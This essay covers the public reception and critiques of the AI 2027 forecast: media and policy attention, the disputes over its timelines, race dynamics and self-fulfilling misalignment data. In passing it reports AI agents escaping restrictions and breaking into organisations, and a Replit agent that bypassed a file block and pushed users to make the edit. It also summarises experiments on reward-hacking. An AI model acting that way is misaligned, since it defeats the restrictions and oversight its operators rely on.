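*AI 2027* reached a much larger audience than forecasts usually do. A *New York Times* photographer took the authors' picture in Berkeley on 27 March 2025, a week before publication, and the newspaper ran a column about the scenario on launch day. In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a reprint of that column, Kokotajlo predicts AIs that are "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so".

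The *AI 2027* team reported that within a few weeks almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. They also appeared on podcasts with very different audiences, including the *Times*'s technology show *Hard Fork*, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's programme and, on 15 April, the Lawfare podcast on law and national security. On 15 May the *Times* published Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

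Videos then brought the story to more people than the text had. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, reported that video adaptations had millions of views. It had made one of them in about nine weeks. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, published in 2026, it described the scenario as "read by millions". That may be true, but the authors' early figure counts visitors, and many people who open a 76-page story do not finish it. Most people who know the scenario have probably learned of it from a video, an interview or a headline, without the footnotes in which the authors express their doubts.

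The scenario also received uneven attention in China. A Chinese technology outlet summarised it less than a day after the launch, under a headline about a "doomsday timeline", and the business site Sina Finance republished the article. But a full Chinese translation, apparently by Google's Gemini, had only 105 views when someone later surveyed the Chinese response.

### Why it travelled

Unlike most forecasts of advanced AI, which give a year and a probability, *AI 2027* describes events month by month and names each model, so journalists can retell it and readers can check it against the news. The panel beside the text, which changes as the reader scrolls, became familiar enough that someone made a video of an anime character dancing in front of it. A San Francisco bar played the video at an "AGI Readiness Happy Hour".

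Kokotajlo's history also gave people a reason to listen. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that a reader who missed the date on Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years. Kokotajlo had also risked about $2 million of his OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company when he left. OpenAI later backed down and let him keep them, as the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* recounts. His refusal made it harder to dismiss him as someone promoting his old employer's products, though it has no bearing on whether his dates are right.

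The timing also helped, because *AI 2027* described in detail something that the leaders of AI companies had already said was coming. Its introduction points out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

The critic titotal had been content to wait for AI 2027's predictions to fail, and wrote a detailed critique of its timeline model only because the scenario kept spreading.

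### What officials did with it

The best-known reader is JD Vance, the American Vice President. On 21 May 2025, six days after the Kokotajlo interview, Douthat published *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), an interview recorded in Rome. The claim that Vance read the scenario comes from his comments about AI in that interview. The Guardian later wrote, in an article carried by the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, that Vance "appeared to reference" the scenario, while Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) states that he read it.

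AI 2027 reached a vice president within seven weeks, which is remarkable for a small nonprofit's work. That is evidence of attention, as are the talks, the podcasts and the congressional staff who have played the authors' tabletop exercise. Showing that the scenario influenced a decision would require an official who said it had changed their mind or a policy document that relied on it, and there is no well-documented case of either.

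The measures governments and companies took in 2026 also have more direct explanations than the influence of AI 2027. OpenAI paused training after its agents broke out of their restrictions, and the White House accord followed a summer of such incidents. Someone who had read AI 2027 might have taken those incidents more seriously and acted sooner, but there would be almost no evidence of this kind of influence.

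The AI Futures Project followed the predictions in *AI 2027* with advice in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026. It calls for slowing research enough to delay superintelligence until 2040 and for spreading power across more companies and countries. Axios saw it first, the *Washington Post* covered it the same day, and Sözcü reported its main proposals to Turkish readers.

### What the critics disputed

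The Guardian quoted Gary Marcus, whom the authors had thanked for his comments on the drafts, as calling the scenario a "work of fiction". Its companies are invented, but the dispute is over whether its steps are plausible, and critics reject different ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy, as earlier technologies did. Buterin accepts most of the story and objects mainly to how easily humanity loses at the end.

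Many readers liked having a concrete scenario to argue with but thought it moved too fast. Max Harms, whose review on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website was mostly admiring, expected events to take slightly longer. He also thought AI companies would release models as good as Agent-3 instead of hiding them, and would be more popular than the scenario's OpenBrain. The authors replied that OpenAI's net approval was already −24%, not far from the −35% they had predicted for OpenBrain in July 2027.

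Steve Newman called the scenario a bet against Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that stays slow limits how fast the whole job can go. AI 2027 estimates that human researchers alone would need about a century to reach superintelligence, and in the story AIs do it in about a year. Newman calculated that this would take a speed-up of around 250 times. If even 1% of the work stayed at human speed, the whole project could never go more than 100 times faster.

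Ryan Greenblatt replied to Newman, with the authors' endorsement, that by then the AIs are better than humans at every research task, so no task has to stay at human speed. He agreed that a shortage of chips for experiments could still hold them back. This is a good reply to Newman's general argument, but it again raises the unsettled question of how far research taste can improve.

The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, who goes by Philip, made a more practical objection. He expected AIs to beat humans on every public benchmark by 2027 or 2028, but thought that some of the knowledge they would need belongs to specialists and companies with strong reasons to guard it. Agent-2 would then be excellent at most tasks but unexpectedly weak at others. He also objected that the timeline forecast requires only 80% reliability. An AI that succeeds at 80% of its tasks has about an 11% chance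 of completing ten in a row (0.8¹⁰), which is far too low for something like an autonomous cyberattack. Lifland replied that the forecast already allows for the difference between benchmarks and real work. Philip answered that it ignored two of his four concerns.

Other critics thought the economy or the public would slow AI down. Azeem Azhar calculated that Donald Trump's tariffs could make a leading datacentre 15% to 17% more expensive. The authors replied that the computing power behind the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. That growth would offset a 17% rise in cost in about six weeks, so they were right not to worry much about tariffs alone.

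Anton Leicht argued that AI progress would slow itself down because successful companies become cautious, serving customers uses up chips needed for research, and the public turns hostile. The authors accepted all three effects but thought the crucial year would be over before they mattered. Leicht had expected this answer, and replied that investors would not keep paying for ever larger datacentres without successful products. The authors pointed to Safe Superintelligence, a company valued at $30 billion with no product. The example shows that investors will fund a company before it has anything to sell, but $30 billion is small compared with what the leading companies spend on datacentres.

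The authors also invited sceptics to bet against them, and the first two bets reveal something about how confident they were:

- Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, so by his estimate the authors had taken the worse side.
- Jan Kulveit bet that by April 2028 *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's forecast of 2021. The authors win $800 if he is wrong and pay $100 if he is right, so they come out ahead on average if the chance that he is wrong exceeds one in nine. The team member who announced the bet disagreed with Kokotajlo about it and joked that they were "basically giving money away to Jan".

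### "Doom delayed"

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, which gave later dates than the old one. Inc reported on 2 January that Kokotajlo was changing his timeline, and the Guardian followed on 6 January with a headline saying that an expert "delays timeline" for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post ran similar articles. Smaller outlets then relayed the news in cruder terms. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) called the forecast a deadline, and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer".

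An Inc article, which a blog reposted as *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), claims that Kokotajlo predicted the world would end in April 2027. That date is about three years too early even for the race ending, and the claim leaves out the slowdown ending.

The articles also exaggerated how far the authors had pushed back their forecasts. Some confused the old mode with a new median. The model's website displayed results based on Lifland's assumptions unless a visitor changed the settings, and according to the AI Futures Project, four newspapers presented these as Kokotajlo's view. Inc gave 2034 as Kokotajlo's new date for superintelligence, which suggests a delay of seven years, but his median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years. Lifland's had moved from 2031 to January 2035.

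The authors are partly to blame, and not only for the title. A reader of Kokotajlo's remark to the *Times* on launch day would reasonably have concluded that he expected superhuman AI in 2027. The AI Futures Project has since changed the model's website to show Kokotajlo's assumptions first.

Headlines about the end of humanity also made the authors sound more certain of that outcome than they are. On AXRP in August 2026, Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, because an AI that already controlled the world could keep people alive using very few of its resources. He recalled that many of the authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the story.

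In April, three months after the headlines, the authors moved their forecast dates earlier again in a post subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

### The alarm of November 2026

Interest in AI 2027 revived most strongly after METR published a report on 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. They measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests and considered any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

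Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, announced that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all". They estimated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

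| Date | What the public heard | The authors' own estimates for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | "by the end of 2027 or so" | Medians of 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2031 (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | "delays timeline" | Medians of December 2030 and January 2035 |
| November 2026 | "in 2027 after all" | 35% to 65% chance before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

Lifland and colleagues put reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. This reverses their February assessment, which gave the speed-up of AI research the lowest mark of all their predictions. But the lead may be only about two months. If algorithms supply half of normal progress, as the scenario assumes, an overall speed-up of 1.7 implies a progress multiplier of 2.4, which OpenBrain passes in January 2027.

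Outsiders also cannot check the evidence properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, and that its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the data was proprietary and could help competitors. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

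Some people with ties to AI companies were as alarmed as the authors. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very many people or overthrow the government. That is much sooner than in *AI 2027*. Mother Jones treats his view as an outlier and notes that the group raising the alarm is small and closely connected. Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was almost as worried, and the authors' new forecast rests mainly on METR's report. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people.

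An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" complained that talk of humanity losing control was confusing because some people meant extinction and others meant a gradual loss of influence. The criticism applies to much of the coverage of *AI 2027*, whose two endings show that people can survive and still have no say in how the world is run.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. He was also puzzled that the report had surprised anyone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he pointed out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier.

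The strongest dissent came from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which used OpenAI's and Google's figures on how their staff use AI. He found that the tasks AI can complete in real research are far shorter than *AI 2027* projected. The gap was also widening, because the length of task that OpenAI's models complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than in the scenario. Naam thinks the forecasters go wrong by relying on test scores, which METR used to measure progress at Anthropic. But his data come from other companies, so they do not show that METR is mistaken about Anthropic.

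On 27 November, Patel (2026) brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. AI 2027's takeoff forecast had included a response to Erdil's argument about research bottlenecks. Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that AIs would set off a runaway improvement of AI software within three years, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Erdil's median for the full automation of work was 2040. Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed that even Erdil's probability was high enough to require a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might one day need a treaty.

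## Whether the story could encourage the race it warns against

Kokotajlo wants to keep a treaty with China possible, but some critics think *AI 2027*, his best-known work, has made one harder to reach. They do not dispute that it is a warning, but they think people who read or hear about it may do more of what it warns against.

This could happen in at least four ways:

- Officials may mainly remember that a Chinese rival is two months behind, and conclude that America has to hurry.
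- A confident, detailed forecast may make the race look inevitable, so that people who could have opposed it do not try.
- The happier ending may look like a winning strategy, in which America slows down for a few months, pools its chips and then beats China.
- Investors and engineers may notice that OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by February 2028 and want to join a company like it.

### The critics' case

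Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, objected shortly after the launch that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She explained why in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. She thinks the authors' emphasis on their forecasting credentials makes the events seem almost inevitable to people who have thought little about AI, while their hope that none of it happens appears in a footnote. She would have preferred them to name the main causes of AI progress and the points where people could change its direction. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found the scenario depressing and discouraging.

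Some predictions influence what they predict. Huang pointed out that this happens in venture capital, where investors who expect a technology to win put money into it, and the money helps it win. People who guessed who the next pope would be had no such influence. AI development is much closer to venture capital than to a papal election, since it depends on what investors, engineers and governments expect.

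Academics worried about race rhetoric long before AI 2027. In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could do harm even if there was no race, for example by encouraging developers to cut corners on safety. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger version of the argument, that the US–China race for global dominance is largely a fiction. On this view, the strong form of the race narrative comes almost entirely from the West, many of its promoters stand to gain from investment or looser rules, and the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies.

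*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines how this rhetoric affects lawmaking. American politicians routinely cite competition with China as a reason for light regulation. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said America should out-innovate China and not burden developers with European-style rules. AI 2027 does not argue for light regulation, but a lobbyist could easily use DeepCent to argue for it.

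The rhetoric could also affect China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a race could end with a rival ahead, a war, or humanity losing control of AI. It says China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence and urges the United States not to provoke it. Reboot's host says that officials who start out believing another country wants to escalate will interpret whatever it does as escalation, and their response then gives it a reason to escalate.

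This is a serious problem for AI 2027, because China's leader commits his country to the race in the story, and China's real leader does not seem to have done so. If American officials believed that part of the story and acted on it, they could give China a reason to race that it had lacked, and the forecast would have helped make one of its less realistic assumptions come true.

### The authors' defence

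In its defense, AI 2027 recommends neither ending in its appendices, and racing leads to human extinction in the story, which would be hard to surpass as a warning against racing.

The authors also think the companies were already heading toward a race. A footnote says that most people the authors have spoken to at these companies do not expect to need a slowdown, because these employees think the AIs will be aligned from the start. The authors ask Anthropic and OpenAI to write ten-page scenarios of their own, to make clear what the companies are aiming for. If the authors had kept quiet, the companies would have continued with the same plans and fewer people would have questioned them.

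By Huang's account, Kokotajlo replied to her that he did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy, but did not expect to influence events that much. He said that policy recommendations would follow, and that people would understand them better once they had seen where the world was heading by default. He also thought there were "no adults in the room", so a broad public conversation was better than asking a few powerful people to use their influence privately. Huang found this reasonable, but she thought he probably underrated his influence and wondered why he had not waited to publish the scenario and the recommendations together.

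Most of this defence holds up, but Kokotajlo's modesty about his influence doesn't add much to it. A story vivid enough to persuade people to slow down can also persuade them to speed up, particularly if they know it from a video or a headline and haven't seen the appendices.

The slowdown ending also makes racing look better than its authors may have intended. The President resumes racing after a short pause and America wins, but only because OpenBrain happened to align its AI in time. A reader who misses this could take the ending as advice to pause briefly and then race as hard as possible.

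### Vance's question

One powerful reader, Vance, told Douthat in a May 2025 interview that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, an earlier guest of Douthat's. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance answered, "I don't know". He said part of the arms race was the question of whether China would pause too if America did. If it did not, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

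In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critic calls this a failure. The critic thinks readers widely take the scenario as a cautionary tale about competition with China, because the thriller plot about the arms race overwhelms the part about safety. Vance's answer fits that reading, since he raised the possibility that China would carry on but not that it would ask to stop. In the story, China's leaders seek a slowdown in both endings, and the American government either refuses or lets the chance pass.

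His answer is still weak evidence that the scenario made him more eager to race. He said he did not know, which does not rule out a pause, and a vice president would probably ask the same question about China without having read anything by Kokotajlo.

The scenario claims that China is close behind and that the AI may take over. A rough calculation shows why it matters to this decision which claim a reader accepts. Suppose an AI takeover counts as 100 units of harm and a Chinese lead as 25, and that pausing would remove the danger of a takeover. The probabilities in the table are invented.

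| What the reader believes | Chance that China takes the lead if America pauses | Chance of AI takeover if America continues | Expected harm from pausing | Expected harm from continuing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither claim yet | 40% | 5% | 10 | 5 | Continue |
| Only that China is close behind | 80% | 5% | 20 | 5 | Continue |
| Only that the AI may take over | 40% | 30% | 10 | 30 | Pause |
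| Both claims | 80% | 30% | 20 | 30 | Pause |

A reader who accepts only the claim about China becomes more committed to racing. One who also accepts the danger of takeover would favor a pause, but less strongly than someone who had heard only about that danger. So the scenario could reduce support for racing among careful readers and increase it among people who remember little except DeepCent.

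### What would show an effect

The idea of a race was already well established in Washington when AI 2027 came out. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), published three months before the scenario, reported that the idea of racing to superintelligence was gaining influence in American politics, but described the dominant view as the more general one that America should keep its technological lead over China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a report that President Biden's senior officials said privately that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI.

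American leaders were still divided in September 2026, 17 months after the scenario's publication. Rendall and colleagues report that Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. A month earlier, Zuckerberg had written that it was important to take actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Amodei, however, called for companies to pace their progress, and Altman agreed. The White House has since begun talks with China and signed its accord with the companies, but neither limits how fast the companies may advance.

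All of this can be explained without AI 2027. Trump repeated a view that was common before April 2025, and Amodei's essay came after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real organisations. Investors hardly needed the scenario, since they could see how fast the companies' revenues were growing.

Better evidence that AI 2027 encouraged a race would come from an official who had been open to a pause, read the scenario and then cited DeepCent as a reason to reject one. It could also come from an internal document in which Chinese officials cited the scenario as proof that America was racing. Evidence that AI 2027 discouraged a race would come from an official who had wanted to race and named Agent-4 as the reason for changing course. In each case, the official's earlier statements would have to show that the view was new.

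Researchers could test the effect on ordinary readers more directly by randomly assigning people to read the race ending, the slowdown ending or an unrelated text, then asking whether America should pause if its best AI seemed to be out of control. With about 1,600 people in each group, they would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. They would need to ask again some months later, because the persuasion effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly faded by then. The AI Futures Project could also question officials and company staff before and after its tabletop exercises to see whether they become more willing to pause.

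### Whether AIs could learn from the story

Some people also worry that AIs will learn to misbehave from reading about AIs that misbehave. If most of the superintelligent AIs described in a language model's training data betray their makers, the model may treat betrayal as the natural way for such a character to act. *AI 2027* accepts part of this theory in its account of how models form an identity, where it says that science-fiction tropes seem to appear in real AI behaviour.

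Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described the worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. He wants researchers to test for the effect and companies to act quickly if the tests confirm it. He has also called it "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

The AI Futures Project's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that the later stages of training shape a model's values far more than the text it is first trained on. Claude, for example, seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, although most people who write on the internet care less about the subject. The reply also describes an AI agent at the software company Replit that was told not to edit a certain file. After Replit blocked its access to the file, the agent wrote a separate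 program to get around the block, then tried to talk users into making the edit for it. The reply attributes this behavior to training that rewards success at tasks, which is also how Agent-4 gets its goals in the scenario.

Their main evidence is a 2025 Anthropic experiment. Researchers trained versions of Claude on invented documents, such as encyclopedia articles and blog posts. One set said Claude never cheated to get a high score, and the other said it cheated constantly. The version trained on the second set cheated more on a hard task where cheating was tempting. But further training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of the difference. The authors admit that a slight increase remained in one condition, which the experiment's paper does not explain.

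A later experiment, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), tested the theory on models with 6.9 billion weights by varying the text used in the first stage of training. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later stages of training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The score comes from multiple-choice questions, so it does not show that the models would plot against a company. But the results weaken the authors' claim that ordinary training mostly solves the problem.

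The authors argue more convincingly that one more story adds almost nothing to a model's training data. If *AI 2027* comes to about 50,000 tokens and a company trains a model on 10 trillion, the scenario makes up one part in 200 million. A thousand copies and retellings would still make up only one part in 200,000. A worried company could also leave such texts out, or add more stories about AIs that behave well, which worked in the 2026 experiment. According to *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, Alexander, who helped write the authors' reply, later described a $5,000 grant to Aaron Silverbook for about five thousand such novels.

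An expert told the authors that texts about a particular named model may matter more than texts about AI in general, because a later model could identify with the one described. AI 2027 uses invented names, so this would matter mainly if events followed the story so closely that a model recognised itself as Agent-4. A commenter on the authors' post suggested that a model may fall back on characters it has read about when a situation is unlike anything in its later training. A superintelligence would often be in such situations. The authors reply that "we've already failed" if anyone has to hope that stray text won't decide a superintelligence's behaviour.

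### AI 2040

In July 2026 the authors published the recommendations that Kokotajlo had promised Huang. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe Plan A, which they think should happen and is plausible enough to aim for. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

This answers much of Huang's criticism, because it gives governments an alternative to racing. But it came 15 months after AI 2027, and Vance had read the scenario without it. People who know the authors only from the 2025 coverage may still think they offer only a disaster and a lucky escape.

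The delay would not stop economic growth. According to a footnote that a reader quotes, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year, even though governments negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production. (The footnote's wording was "200x orders of magnitude", which the reader pointed out as a probable mistake.) Leaders would therefore give up much less than under a ban on AI, which makes the deal easier to accept.

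Such fast growth could also make the deal harder to keep. Rendall and colleagues note that scholars have long seen uneven growth between countries as a cause of war. If one country grew by 80% a year and the other by 70%, after ten years the first would have grown about 1.8 times as much as the second. Each government would have to keep its promises while the balance of power shifted, and would need a reliable way to check that the other was doing the same. The need for such checks is also one of the obstacles to a pause in AI 2027's slowdown ending.

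Readers of the announcement admired the plan's detail but were less sure about its politics. One reader, Tóth Csaba, objected that it assumes America's leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's worldview by 2028, including the belief that AI is inseparable from competition with China. He thinks most politicians see AI and competition with China as separate issues. He also doubted that a government that believed superintelligence was so dangerous would leave it to private companies. He thought taking over the companies would be easier to explain to voters than a treaty, and said the plan doesn't consider that option.

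His objection also shows why AI 2027 cannot easily avoid the risk of encouraging a race. To want the treaty, a president has to believe that superintelligence is near and would be decisive. A president who believed that but thought American companies could control superintelligence would have a strong reason to build it before China did.
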